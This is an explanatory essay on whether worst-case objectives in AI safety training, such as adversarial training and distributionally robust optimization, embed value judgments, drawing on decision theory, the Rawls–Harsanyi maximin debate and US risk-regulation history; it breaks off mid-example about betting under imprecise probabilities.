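# Is worst-case optimization a hidden value judgment in AI safety methods?

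## Rules for choosing under uncertainty, and how training an AI system applies one

Worst-case optimization means picking the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Statisticians and engineers have used it since the middle of the twentieth century. Several of the main methods in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from doing harm, also use it. Ordinary machine learning looks at how a system does on average, while researchers who use these methods train a system on the inputs it handles worst, or judge it by the group of people it serves worst. The choice between these standards can rest on facts, such as whether an attacker is searching for the system's weak point. It can also rest on a value judgment about how much outcomes or people should count, which facts alone do not settle. Telling the two apart requires knowing something about the available rules and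 about when, in the making of an AI system, somebody picks one.

### Where training needs a rule

An AI model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train one, engineers run it on a case, such as a photograph to label or a sentence to continue, and compute a loss, a number that is higher for worse answers. Some training instead uses a reward, which is higher for better behaviour. A reward is a loss with its sign reversed, so the same account covers both.

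A change to the parameters that improves the answers on blurred photographs may worsen the answers on sharp ones. Before an algorithm can adjust the parameters, somebody has to decide how to combine thousands or billions of separate losses into a single number for the algorithm to reduce. Training therefore needs a loss, a distribution of cases (which kinds there are and how often each occurs) and a rule for combining the losses.

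The combining rule attracts the least discussion, because nearly everyone uses the average. Holland and Tanabe (2021), in *Learning criteria going beyond the usual risk*, traced this habit through the theory and the standard textbooks of machine learning, where good performance almost always means a small average loss on new data. With θ for the parameters, z for a case, ℓ(θ, z) for the loss and P for the distribution of cases, the ordinary objective is

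$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P}\,[\ell(\theta, z)]$$

The symbol 𝔼 stands for the expected value, the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Nobody knows P exactly, so engineers minimize the plain average over the n cases in their training data.

Holland and Tanabe see no reason to consider only the mean, apart from convenience and precedent. The precedent seems to come partly from early learning theory, which dealt with classifiers that were simply right or wrong. When a loss can only be 0 or 1, its average determines its whole distribution. This is no longer true when losses vary in size, because many small errors can have the same average as one disaster among otherwise perfect results.

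A worst-case method puts a maximum where the average stood:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{z \in U} \; \ell(\theta, z)$$

U is the uncertainty set, the cases among which the method finds the worst. P no longer appears in the formula, so how often a case occurs doesn't matter, only whether it belongs to U. The result can therefore depend heavily on where someone sets the boundary of U. Sometimes the objective is meaningless without a boundary. Holland and Tanabe give the example of estimating the mean of a quantity that follows a bell curve. Arbitrarily extreme values are possible, though extremely improbable, so every estimate has an infinite worst-case error and the rule gives no basis for choosing a good estimate over a bad one.

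### Known risk and ambiguity

Whether it makes sense to drop P depends partly on how well anyone knows it. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, the economists Hansen and Sargent distinguish risk, where the outcome is unknown but its probabilities are known, from ambiguity, where it is unclear how much weight to give competing accounts of the probabilities. They add misspecification, the possibility that all the accounts are flawed in some unknown way. The distinction between risk and ambiguity goes back to Frank Knight in 1921, and ambiguity is also called Knightian uncertainty.

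Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment shows that people treat known and unknown odds differently. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, yet would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference suggests that black is less likely than red and the second that it is more likely, so no single probability for black fits both. The preferred bets both have known odds, and the preference for such bets is called ambiguity aversion. Risk aversion differs because it can occur even when the odds are known. A person who takes 50 dollars over a fair coin toss for 110 knows the odds, but gives up some expected value to avoid the chance of getting nothing.

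Both situations occur in AI. A developer with millions of logged conversations can measure how often users ask about drug doses. Predicting next year's rate, once the product has spread to people nobody had in mind, is much closer to the urn case.

### One choice under five rules

Suppose model A loses 1 in ordinary cases and model B loses 10. In rare cases, which make up 1 per cent of the total, A loses 12 and B loses 11.

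The expected loss is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 12 = 1.11 for A and 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 11 = 10.01 for B, so A is far better on average.

The worst-case rule looks only at the worst loss each model can suffer, 12 for A and 11 for B, and picks B. Decision theorists call the rule maximin when outcomes are gains and minimax when they are losses. The statistician Abraham Wald made it a foundation of statistics, taking the idea from John von Neumann's theory of games. As Owhadi and Scovel (2018), in *Towards Machine Wald*, describe the set-up, a statistician plays against the universe: the statistician picks a method of estimation θ, and the universe picks the true distribution μ from a set 𝒜 of candidates. The best method is the one that achieves

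$$\inf_\theta \; \sup_{\mu \in \mathcal{A}} \; \mathcal{E}(\theta, \mu)$$

where inf and sup are, near enough, minimum and maximum. The error ℰ is itself an average over the data that μ might generate. Wald's rule is thus pessimistic about which distribution is the true one and perfectly ordinary about the luck of the draw within it.

Minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. Regret is the difference between an option's loss in a situation and the lowest loss any option could have had there. In ordinary cases the lowest loss is 1, so A has no regret and B has a regret of 9. In rare cases the lowest loss is 11, so A has a regret of 1 and B has none. A's largest regret is 1 and B's is 9, so the rule picks A. Like the worst-case rule, minimax regret uses no probabilities, but here the two rules pick different options.

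Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst x per cent of cases, for a chosen x. It comes from finance, where it is also called expected shortfall. At 5 per cent, the worst 5 of 100 cases are the rare case and 4 ordinary ones, so CVaR is (12 + 4 × 1) / 5 = 3.2 for A and (11 + 4 × 10) / 5 = 10.2 for B, and A has the lower CVaR. At 1 per cent, only the rare case counts, so B has the lower CVaR, at 11 against 12 for A.

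The Hurwicz rule scores an option by a weighted average of its best and worst outcomes. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed it in 1951 for situations with too little evidence to assign any probabilities. With equal weights, option A scores 6.5 and option B scores 10.5.

| Rule | Model A | Model B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 1.11 | 10.01 | A |
| Worst loss | 12 | 11 | B |
| Largest regret | 1 | 9 | A |
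| CVaR, worst 5 per cent | 3.2 | 10.2 | A |
| CVaR, worst 1 per cent | 12 | 11 | B |
| Hurwicz, equal weights | 6.5 | 10.5 | A |

Regret aside, these rules differ here in a single number, the weight w that falls on the rare case. A scores 1 + 11w and B scores 10 + w, and the two are level at w = 0.9. Expected value sets w at the rare case's real frequency, 0.01. CVaR over the worst 5 per cent raises it to 0.2, and the worst-case rule raises it to 1. B comes out ahead only under a rule that puts more than nine tenths of the weight on something that happens once in a hundred cases. (Whether such a weight expresses a belief or an attitude to risk is a separate dispute.)

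Expected loss takes rare disasters into account. If A's loss in the rare case were above 902, B would have the lower expected loss as well as the better worst case. When a rare outcome is bad enough, and both its size and its probability can be estimated, minimising expected loss and minimising worst-case loss lead to the same choice. The two rules disagree when a slightly better worst case requires much worse results in ordinary use.

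### Between the average and the maximum

CVaR helps show what separates the rules because it equals the ordinary mean when the fraction is 100 per cent and approaches the maximum as the fraction shrinks towards zero. *Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning* (2024) therefore treats the level as a setting that a system's operators can use to state how risk-averse they are. In the example, the choice switches from A to B when the fraction falls below about 1.1 per cent, but the losses and their frequencies do not determine which fraction to use.

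The definition hides a small trap. A common version takes the average of all losses at or above a threshold, here the loss that 95 per cent of cases do not exceed. For model A that threshold is 1, every case loses at least 1, and the "worst 5 per cent" turns out to include everything, so that the answer is 1.11 again. Where many cases share the same loss, *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives* (2026) falls back on a second formula that avoids the ambiguity. It pictures an adversary who may shift probability towards bad cases, within a cap:

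$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(L) = \sup\{\,\mathbb{E}[qL] : 0 \le q \le 1/\tau,\; \mathbb{E}[q] = 1\,\}$$

L is the loss, τ is the chosen fraction, and q is the factor by which the adversary multiplies each case's probability. *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning* (2026) calls the result an "adversarially reweighted expectation". For the worst 5 per cent, q is capped at 20, so the rare case's probability can rise from 1 per cent to at most 20 per cent. That gives 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 12 = 3.2 for A, as before.

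Now suppose that nobody knows how common the rare case is, except that it makes up at most 20 per cent of the total. The worst expected loss is again 3.2 for A and 10.2 for B. Someone who knows the odds and dislikes bad tails can write down the same objective and train the same model as someone who does not know the odds and prepares for the worst of them, so a reader cannot tell from the objective alone which reason was behind it.

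Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, separate aversion to risk from aversion to ambiguity by giving each its own parameter. The first is the CVaR fraction, and the second controls the size of a credal set, a set of probability distributions that are all plausible given the training data. The set is larger where data are scarcer. If it contains only the best-fitting distribution, their rule minimizes either the expected loss or its CVaR, depending on the CVaR fraction. If the set is wider and the CVaR fraction is 100 per cent, the rule minimizes the worst expected loss over the set, which is averse to ambiguity and neutral towards risk. If the set includes every possible distribution, the rule becomes Wald's minimax, whatever the CVaR fraction. They argue that a careful system needs both parameters, because CVaR guards only against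 bad outcomes under the estimated distribution, and that estimate may be wrong where data are scarce.

These settings also affect a trained model's outputs. Löhr and colleagues consider a forecaster of two possible outcomes whose true probabilities are 80 and 20 per cent. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurs, and forecasting the true probabilities minimizes its average. A CVaR objective ignores all losses below some threshold. With a threshold of one half, a forecast of 61 per cent for the likelier outcome already brings that outcome's loss down to the threshold, so a higher forecast has no further benefit. Giving the remaining 39 per cent to the less likely outcome reduces the loss there, so the best forecast becomes 61 and 39 per cent. A model trained as intended on this objective therefore states probabilities that differ from the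 true ones.

Hurwicz considered the extreme case, in which there are no probabilities at all, and asked what would justify looking only at the best and worst outcomes. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) gives a simplified version of his answer, which uses three principles. First, the ranking of options doesn't depend on which situation carries which outcome. Second, it doesn't change when two situations are merged, provided no available option distinguishes them. Third, an option that is at least as good as another in every situation ranks at least as high. Suppose one option loses 12, 12 and 1 in three situations, and another loses 1, 1 and 12. Neither option distinguishes the first two situations, so they can be merged, which leaves losses of 12 and 1 for the first option and 1 and 12 for the second. These differ only in how the situations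 are labeled, so the two options must rank equally, even though the first does badly in twice as many situations. Together with the third principle, this implies that only the best and worst outcomes can affect the ranking.

These assumptions contradict one another if the last principle is strengthened slightly, so that an option that is never worse and sometimes better must rank strictly higher. Losses of 1, 1 and 12 would then beat losses of 1, 12 and 12, even though the assumptions already tie the first option with a reordering of the second. Merging situations freely is also reasonable only for someone who has no idea how probable each one is, and a team with a large body of training data rarely knows so little. Hansen and Sargent warn that considering only best guesses overlooks adverse possibilities, while considering only bad outcomes can produce extreme policies that do poorly in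 normal conditions.

### Where safety methods put the maximum

AI safety methods insert a maximum in four places, and they seldom discard the average altogether. The most direct place is the input. In adversarial training, engineers search for a small change δ to each input x that makes the model fail, and train on the result:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \ell(\theta;\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

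Here y is the right answer and Δ is the set of permitted changes. Training scores each example under the worst permitted change, but still weights examples by how often they occur.

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) turns this inside out. The maximum runs over whole populations, for instance over age groups or over possible future mixtures of users, and the average sits within each:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q}\,[\ell(\theta, z)]$$

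Handling one person badly has little effect on the result of this formula unless that person belongs to a group in 𝒬 that fares badly as a whole.

Designers of systems that learn by acting also face uncertainty about the reward, since they may have several candidate accounts of what people want, and about the environment in which the system will run. Pessimistic methods choose the behaviour with the highest worst-case expected reward across the candidates, or in some versions the one with the smallest worst-case regret. These two rules can select different behaviours, as in the example of models A and B.

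Finally, a developer may apply the worst-case rule to test results, after training or between rounds of it. In red-teaming, testers search for inputs or situations that make a system behave harmfully, and the developer may hold back a release because of the worst behaviour they find. The uncertainty set is then whatever the testers thought to try, so the maximum harm found can rise but not fall as they keep searching.

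## The argument that a worst-case objective contains a value judgment

The charge that a worst-case objective hides a value judgment rests on four premises:

1. Data do not settle which rule should combine losses across cases.
2. Different rules protect different cases and people, at different costs.
3. Preferring one such trade to another requires a judgment of how much each loss matters.
4. Developers fix the rule, often without stating that judgment.

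If all four hold, the objective contains a judgment about whose losses matter, and the people affected by the results may never learn about that judgment.

The rare cases in which models A and B lose 12 and 11 might all be requests from one small group, the 1 per cent of users who write in a minority language. Choosing B would then lower each minority-language user's loss by 1 unit and raise every other user's by 9. Since there are 99 other users for each member of the group, B adds 891 units of loss elsewhere for each unit it removes there. A developer who follows the worst-case rule accepts this trade, and one who follows the average refuses it. The developer can get every number in this calculation from logs, but not how much one person's loss should count against another's.

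### How much evidence is enough

Philosophers of science argued over a similar claim long before language models existed. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that because evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We demand more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Statisticians face the same decision when they pick a significance level. At 5 per cent, they accept being wrong about one time in twenty, and Rudner quoted a textbook's statement that there was "nothing sacred" about the usual levels. He also named Wald among those who had already hinted at the argument.

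Scientists might avoid value judgments by reporting how probable a hypothesis is and leaving its acceptance to others. Rudner answered that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted a hypothesis about the probability. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, disagreed, arguing that scientists should not accept hypotheses of any kind because they cannot know what people will do with them. A veterinarian inoculating a pet monkey may need less certainty that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus than a physician inoculating a child. If the scientist gives both of them the same probability, each can weigh how bad an error would be for their own patient. Jeffrey conceded that this looks little like science as we know it, since textbooks list Maxwell's equations without probabilities.

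Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argued that his remedy comes too late. "Inductive risk" is the philosopher Carl Hempel's term for the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, and Douglas found such risks well before that decision. One of her examples is a 1978 study of rats dosed with dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver on three occasions and counted different numbers of tumours. On the last occasion, seven experts could not agree and settled the diagnoses by majority vote. A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will raise few false alarms but miss some cancers, which can lead to rules that protect the public too little, while one who calls them all malignant may burden industry needlessly. Whoever later receives a single probability of harm cannot see how the pathologists handled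 the borderline slides. Douglas held that values may help to decide which errors to tolerate but are not evidence that a hypothesis is true.

The argument still has critics. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts some of the criticism of Rudner's version but argues on practical grounds that his conclusion holds for scientists who advise policy makers.

Jeffrey's remedy suits some AI systems better than others. A weather model can report a 30 per cent chance of rain and let the user decide whether to take an umbrella, but a chatbot that refuses a question about drug doses has acted on somebody's view of which mistake is worse. Even for forecasts, the remedy requires undistorted probabilities, and Löhr and colleagues showed that training on CVaR can distort them. This supports the third premise, at least for systems that act. People who train such a system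 cannot avoid trading one kind of error against another.

### Prudence in American regulation

Regulators had a version of this dispute in the 1980s. American agencies that estimated cancer risks chose cautious assumptions wherever the science was uncertain, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) openly aimed for a "plausible upper bound". Nichols and Zeckhauser, two policy scholars at Harvard, criticized this practice in *The Perils of Prudence* (1986). Assessors assumed that factories ran at full capacity, that somebody spent a whole life outdoors at the most polluted spot, and that humans reacted like the most sensitive strain of laboratory animal. Each assumption looked reasonable by itself, but such assumptions compound. If a risk is the product of five independent factors and the assessor doubles the expected value of each, the estimate is 32 times too high. Nichols and Zeckhauser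 wrote that many of these nominally technical decisions were really unacknowledged choices about values and policies.

They also doubted that the caution made people safer. Suppose substance A is twice as dangerous as substance B, but assessors overstate A's risk by a factor of 2 and B's by a factor of 10. B now looks two and a half times as dangerous as A, and a regulator who trusts the figures will control the wrong one. The letter *Risk Assessment at OSHA* disputed their account of the facts, replying that the workplace safety agency used best estimates, not upper bounds.

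In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body that oversees federal environmental reviews, issued a separate rule that required a "worst case analysis" in some environmental impact statements. The rule applied when an agency lacked important information about possible harm and getting it was impossible or too expensive. If the agency went ahead, it had to describe the worst case and indicate its probability. Yost (1983), who had led the drafting as the Council's general counsel, called the basic requirements simple and meant them for rare but important circumstances. The risk researcher Paul Slovic told the Council that "no one knows how to do a worst case analysis", a comment the Supreme Court later quoted (opinion on FindLaw). Others complained that anyone can make a worst case worse by adding another variable to the scenario. Engineers face the same problem when they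 set the bounds of an uncertainty set.

The Council withdrew the requirement in 1986, writing in the Federal Register that it could breed "endless hypothesis and speculation". Agencies still had to evaluate low-probability catastrophes if credible scientific evidence supported the analysis. Oddly, the new rule no longer required them to indicate how probable an impact was, although the Council encouraged them to do so where they had reliable figures. Some commenters objected that the change would weaken environmental protection. The Council denied this and called the new approach "less sensational" and more professional.

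In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Supreme Court held unanimously that the underlying statute did not require a worst-case analysis either. The case concerned a planned ski resort in Washington State. The state's game department feared that more than half of the local mule deer might disappear, while the Forest Service put the possible loss at 15 per cent. The Court added that the Forest Service could lawfully have approved the resort even if the entire herd would be lost, as long as it had followed the required procedure. The law journal comment *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council and the New "Worst Case Analysis" Regulation* points out that the tanker Exxon Valdez had spilled over ten million gallons of oil off Alaska five weeks before the ruling.

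The precedent fits AI only in part. The old rule required officials to consider the worst case, but let them decide how much weight to give harm to the deer relative to the benefits for skiers. A developer who trains on a worst-case objective fixes that weighting in advance, and the algorithm applies it without an official reconsidering it at the end. A published red-teaming report resembles the environmental rule more closely, because its readers can still consider whether the worst finding outweighs the system's benefits.

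A recent case about whales comes closer to training. The National Marine Fisheries Service had to judge whether lobster fishing threatened the endangered North Atlantic right whale, and it made pessimistic assumptions where it was uncertain. A federal appeals court ruled for the lobstermen (Justia, *Maine Lobstermen's Association v. National Marine Fisheries Service*, 2023). Judge Douglas Ginsburg wrote, "It is not the province of a scientific consultant to pick whales over people" (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *Right Whale Protections Not Scientifically Based, D.C. Cir. Says*, 2023). The critical commentary *Turning Tides* objects that the ruling contradicts what legislators said in 1979 about species for which data are limited. Both sides seem to agree that the pessimistic assumptions favoured the whales, but they disagree about whether Congress had already told the agency to favour them.

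### Where the premises give way

The first two premises hold only some of the time. If one model has the lowest loss in every case, it is the best choice under every rule, with no trade-off. Facts can also make the rules agree. Model B has the lower average loss if A's loss in the rare case is large enough, or if attackers send the system many rare cases. Anyone who wants a low expected loss should then choose B, even if they give the worst case no extra weight.

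A developer may also pick a rule for reasons unrelated to anyone's losses. A theorist can prove a bound on the worst case without knowing the distribution of cases, and some objectives are easier to compute. This is a fair objection to the third premise if the premise describes how developers actually reason. Rudner's claim was that a full account of why a hypothesis deserves acceptance would have to include a value judgment. He thought whether every scientist consciously makes one was a question for psychologists and sociologists. The third premise works better if it is also about what justifies a choice. A theorist who proves that a model's loss never exceeds 12 has not weighed anyone's interests. But someone who deploys that model in place of one with a much better average gives users worse results on average, and the ease of the proof doesn't justify that choice to them, even if it explains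 it.

The strongest objection is that averaging is a value judgment too. Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted regulators to use expected values, and gave an example with two chemicals. Chemical A gives each exposed person a 1 in 10,000 chance of cancer per year. Chemical B is probably harmless, but there is a 5 per cent chance that its risk is 1 in 1,000, so its average risk is 1 in 20,000. B is the better choice for a single person, however much that person dislikes risk, because the only possible outcomes are cancer and no cancer, and B makes cancer less likely.

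The choice is less clear for a whole population. Among 100,000 exposed people, A causes about 10 cancers a year, while B causes either none or about 100, with an average of 5. Someone who thinks 100 cancers in one year are more than twenty times as bad as 10 will prefer A. Nichols and Zeckhauser mention observers who think the loss from an accident rises with the square of the number of people killed. If the same rule applied to cancers, 100 would be a hundred times as bad as 10. Nichols and Zeckhauser are "extremely skeptical" of such views and may be right, but their position is also a view about how much outcomes should count.

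The plain average used in machine learning also contains a value judgment. It counts a unit of loss the same wherever it falls, and it counts a user who sends a thousand requests a thousand times. Many people would find equal weights easier to accept than a trade of 891 units for one, but that is a moral reaction and can't be derived from the data. A ban on pessimism requires a value judgment too. A 2025 presidential order tells American agencies to rely on "overly precautionary assumptions" only where the law requires it or they are otherwise pertinent, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *President Signs EO to Restore Gold Standard for Science*. An official applying the order has to judge how much precaution is enough.

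The argument therefore shows that every training objective contains a value judgment, at least when the rules lead to different choices and someone intends to use the result. It gives no reason to be more suspicious of the maximum than of the mean. A critic of worst-case methods has to show that the judgment they contain is a bad one, or that developers hide it more than they would hide a different judgment.

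### What "hidden" can mean

A value judgment can be hidden because nobody states it, because somebody states it but never defends it, or because the people it affects cannot change it. The fourth premise looks weak if only the first sense counts, since anyone who can read the formula in a paper can see the maximum. In that sense the average is arguably better hidden, because researchers adopt it from habit, much as, in Douglas's account, they take their significance level from tradition or the settings of a statistics package.

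Publishing the formula for a worst-case objective discloses only part of the value judgment. Nichols and Zeckhauser noted that most policy makers knew the EPA's cancer figures were upper bounds, but far fewer realised how many cautious steps went into them or how large the combined effect was. The formula likewise does not show the 891. To state the whole judgment, a developer would have to report how much the worst case improved and how much ordinary performance declined as a result, preferably in comparison with a model trained for average performance.

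Developers can state a judgment in full without giving a reason for it. The usual reason for conservative risk estimates was that government should "err on the side of safety", but in the example of the two chemicals, an individual who picks A to be safe doubles the expected risk of cancer. Nichols and Zeckhauser proposed that if people dread cancer more than other deaths, officials should give cancer deaths more weight when they set policy, without changing the probabilities. A developer can do something similar by assigning a larger loss to severe harms and then taking the ordinary average. Readers can dispute that number more easily than they can dispute a maximum, which gives the worst case all the weight even when it is only slightly worse, and which may express a belief about the odds and not a preference.

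Users may be unable to change a developer's value judgment, even if the developer has stated and defended it well. Jeffrey considered whether scientists could solve the problem of the child and the monkey by adopting the strictest standard that any user might need. He rejected this because the verdict would be wrong for everyone with less strict needs. Users of a trained model are in a similar position, since the same parameters serve both a worried parent and a crime novelist. Developers could let operators choose the level of caution, though some errors harm people who are neither developers nor operators. Unlike Jeffrey's veterinarian, who could ask for the probability and decide again, a novelist whose chatbot declines to describe a poisoning usually has no probability to ask for.

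## Objections to maximin in decision theory, and the replies

Critics of the value judgment in a worst-case objective can draw on a long dispute in decision theory about maximin. Hardly anyone in that dispute defends maximin for every choice. The open questions are whether it is reasonable when nobody knows the odds, and how much a person may sensibly give up to follow it.

### From statistics to justice

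Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, traced maximin to a 1939 paper by Wald and linked it to the view that probabilities are objective facts, which a person may not know. Wald took the idea from the theory of games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, so an opponent has a reason to choose whatever hurts the player most. Many of the objections start from the fact that nature has no such reason.

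Harsanyi (1975) writes in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* that maximin and its relatives were the prevailing view from the mid-1940s to the mid-1950s. Theorists then noticed how many unacceptable decisions these rules recommend, and most of them became Bayesians. Bayesians assign every possibility a probability, subjective if necessary, and maximize expected utility, where utility measures how much a person values an outcome.

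The philosopher John Rawls revived maximin in 1971, in *A Theory of Justice*. He imagined people choosing the institutions of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what place they would have in it. He argued that they would use maximin and therefore prefer the institutions under which the worst-off do best, a rule he called the difference principle. The economist John Harsanyi had used much the same thought experiment in the 1950s. His choosers assumed they had an equal chance of being anyone and maximized expected utility, so they preferred the society with the highest average utility.

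### A job in Chicago

Harsanyi's main example is a New Yorker with two job offers. One is a tedious, badly paid job in New York. The other is an excellent job in Chicago, but taking it means flying there the next day. The worst outcome of choosing New York is being stuck with a poor job, while the worst outcome of choosing Chicago is dying in a plane crash. Maximin therefore requires choosing New York, however unlikely a crash is and however much better the Chicago job is. Harsanyi called it extremely irrational to let such unlikely events decide everything. He wrote that somebody who took the rule seriously could never cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married, and would soon end up in a mental institution.

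He conceded that maximin sometimes gives reasonable advice, but only when it does as well or almost as well as maximizing expected utility. He thought maximin goes wrong whenever the two rules lead to very different results.

Harsanyi also argued that nobody can avoid using probabilities. Someone might be offered a free choice between 100 dollars if candidate X wins an election and 100 dollars if X loses. Taking the first bet implicitly gives X at least an even chance. Similarly, he claimed, a person who follows maximin acts as if the worst possibility were certain or nearly so, and is still responsible for a foolish choice even if they never wrote that probability down.

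This last step doesn't quite work, because the worst possibility for the first bet is that X loses, and for the second it is that X wins. A maximin chooser, who is indifferent between the bets, would have to be certain both that X will lose and that X will win. The political theorist Jon Elster had a different complaint. He wrote in 1983 that one could get a political scientist to state the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but he questioned whether anyone would act on the number.

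Besides the election bet, Harsanyi could rely on a proof by Bayesian theorists that anyone who satisfies a few postulates of rational choice must act as if maximizing expected utility for some set of probabilities. One postulate is that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A defender of maximin therefore has to say which postulate a reasonable person may break.

### Scarce medicine

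Harsanyi's other cases apply the rule to people instead of possible futures. In one, a doctor has two patients with pneumonia and enough antibiotic for one. Patient A is otherwise healthy, while patient B has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. Harsanyi held that the difference principle requires treating B, who is worse off, whereas it is common sense to treat A, who would benefit far more.

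Harsanyi's example is less clear than he presented it. If the untreated patient dies within days, the worst outcome is about equally bad whoever gets the drug. Rawls's more detailed version of the principle breaks such ties by the position of the second-worst-off person, which favours treating A. Harsanyi gets his result by ranking the patients by their condition before treatment.

Another case avoids this difficulty. In it, an extremely expensive treatment would very slightly help one severely disabled person, and society can pay for it only by denying higher education to some of its most brilliant members. The disabled person is the worst-off either way, so the difference principle requires the treatment no matter how many others lose or how much they lose. Arrow gave a similar example of medical procedures that keep people barely alive, with little satisfaction, and reduce everyone else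 to poverty.

Rawls answered in two ways. In his book he suggested that such conflicts will not arise in practice, because when the better-off gain, the worst-off generally gain too. Arrow thought this plainly false, since a government can cut taxes for the rich and welfare payments at the same time. He added that if it were true, maximin and maximizing the sum of utilities would lead to the same policies, so the choice between them would not matter.

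Rawls later answered that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", meant for the basic institutions of a society and not for doctors and their patients. Harsanyi replied in a postscript that the medical cases do not depend on scale. A health service must decide whether to favour the patients who would benefit most or the most hopelessly ill, a decision that affects hundreds of thousands of people. He asked whether Rawls believed that different moral principles apply above some number of people.

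Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, also insisted that maximin as a standard of fairness and maximin as a rule for uncertain choices are "two very different things", and tried to defend the first without the second. The medical cases then count only against the standard of fairness, and the Chicago job only against the rule for uncertain choices. (Worst-case rules across social groups raise the question of fairness directly.)

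### Small differences and long lists

The Chicago job shows that maximin ignores probabilities. Maximin also ignores every outcome except each option's worst. Suppose one option yields 0 in one situation and 100 in another, while a second option yields 1 in both. Maximin picks the second, and would still do so if the 1 shrank to 0.00001 and the 100 grew to a million. If the second option's payoff then fell just below 0, the ranking would reverse, although the payoff had barely changed.

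Defenders can reply that the second option is right against an opponent who controls the situation and wants the chooser to lose. Critics accept this, but point out that the reply depends on the fact that the opponent has this control and this aim. Without an opponent, defenders have to explain why a gain of 0.00001 in one situation should outweigh a gain of a million in another.

Maximin's recommendation also depends on which outcomes are listed. Harsanyi assumed that the New Yorker had no chance of dying soon except in a plane crash. If the list includes being hit by a car in New York, both jobs have death as their worst outcome, and maximin no longer favours either. Similarly, maximin doesn't favour staying home over crossing the street if the list includes dying at home. Listing every outcome often makes the rule useless in cases where a shorter list makes it absurdly cautious.

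The choices made by rival rules can also depend on how the situations are listed. One such rule gives equal probabilities to all situations when nothing is known about them. *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* (Gustafsson, 2022) gives an example in which one option yields 8 in the first situation and 2 in the second, and another yields 1 and 7. The averages are 5 and 4, so the first option wins. If the second situation is split into two with the same payoffs, as one might split "rain" into "light rain" and "heavy rain", the averages become 4 and 5, and the second option wins.

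This kind of splitting doesn't affect maximin's rankings, but maximin treats an option that yields 1 and 1 as no worse than one that yields 1 and 2. Ranking the second option higher leads to the same contradiction as the stronger version of Hurwicz's third principle. Gustafsson concludes that every plausible rule for choosing without probabilities depends on how one divides up the situations.

### No rule meets every condition

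The mathematician John Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, listed ten conditions that a rule for choosing in complete ignorance might be expected to meet, and checked four standard rules against them. Each rule breaks at least one condition.

| Rule | What should make no difference, but does |
|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | Splitting a situation into two identical ones |
| Maximin | Adding the same amount to every option in one situation |
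| Hurwicz | The same addition; also, tossing a coin between two equally ranked options |
| Minimax regret | Adding a new option to the list |

A choice between two models shows how maximin fails. Model A loses 1 in ordinary cases and 12 in rare ones, while model B loses 10 and 11. Maximin picks B because its worst loss is smaller. Suppose a network fault adds a loss of 20 to every ordinary case, whichever model is running. The worst losses become 21 for A and 30 for B, so maximin switches to A, even though the difference between the models is unchanged in every situation. One might reply that ordinary cases matter more once they have become so bad, but if the numbers already measure how much each loss matters, this reply counts the severity of those losses twice.

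Minimax regret passes this test but fails another. When only A and B are available, it picks A. If a third model, C, is added that loses 100 in ordinary cases and nothing in rare ones, the best achievable loss in rare cases becomes 0. A's largest regret then rises to 12 and B's to 11, while C's is 99. The rule now picks B instead of A, even though the only change was adding a model that nobody would choose.

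No rule can meet all ten conditions, so breaking one of them doesn't by itself disqualify maximin. But this defence applies only under complete ignorance. If someone knows that rare cases make up 1 per cent of the total, they can split those cases into any number of kinds and the kinds will still add up to 1 per cent. Expected utility with known probabilities therefore avoids the problem that defeats the equal-probability rule.

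### Two bets on one coin

Someone who doesn't know the exact odds may still be able to narrow a probability down to a range. They can then calculate each option's expected utility for every probability in the range and rank the options by their lowest values. This rule, maximizing minimum expected utility, uses the least favorable odds in the range for each option but takes an ordinary average once those odds are fixed, much as Wald's rule did.

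Nate Soares, writing on the forum LessWrong as So8res, describes a conversation with a friend who followed this rule. The friend, whom he calls Sir Percy, thinks the chance that a certain coin landed heads is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. One bet wins 60 cents on heads and loses 50 on tails, and the other does the reverse. For the bet on heads the worst probability is 0.4, which gives

$$0.4 \times 60 - 0.6 \times 50 = -6$$

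For the bet on tails, the worst probability of heads is 0.6, which again gives an expected value of minus 6 cents. Sir Percy refuses each bet on its own but gladly takes both together, because one wins 60 cents and the other loses 50 whichever way the coin lands.

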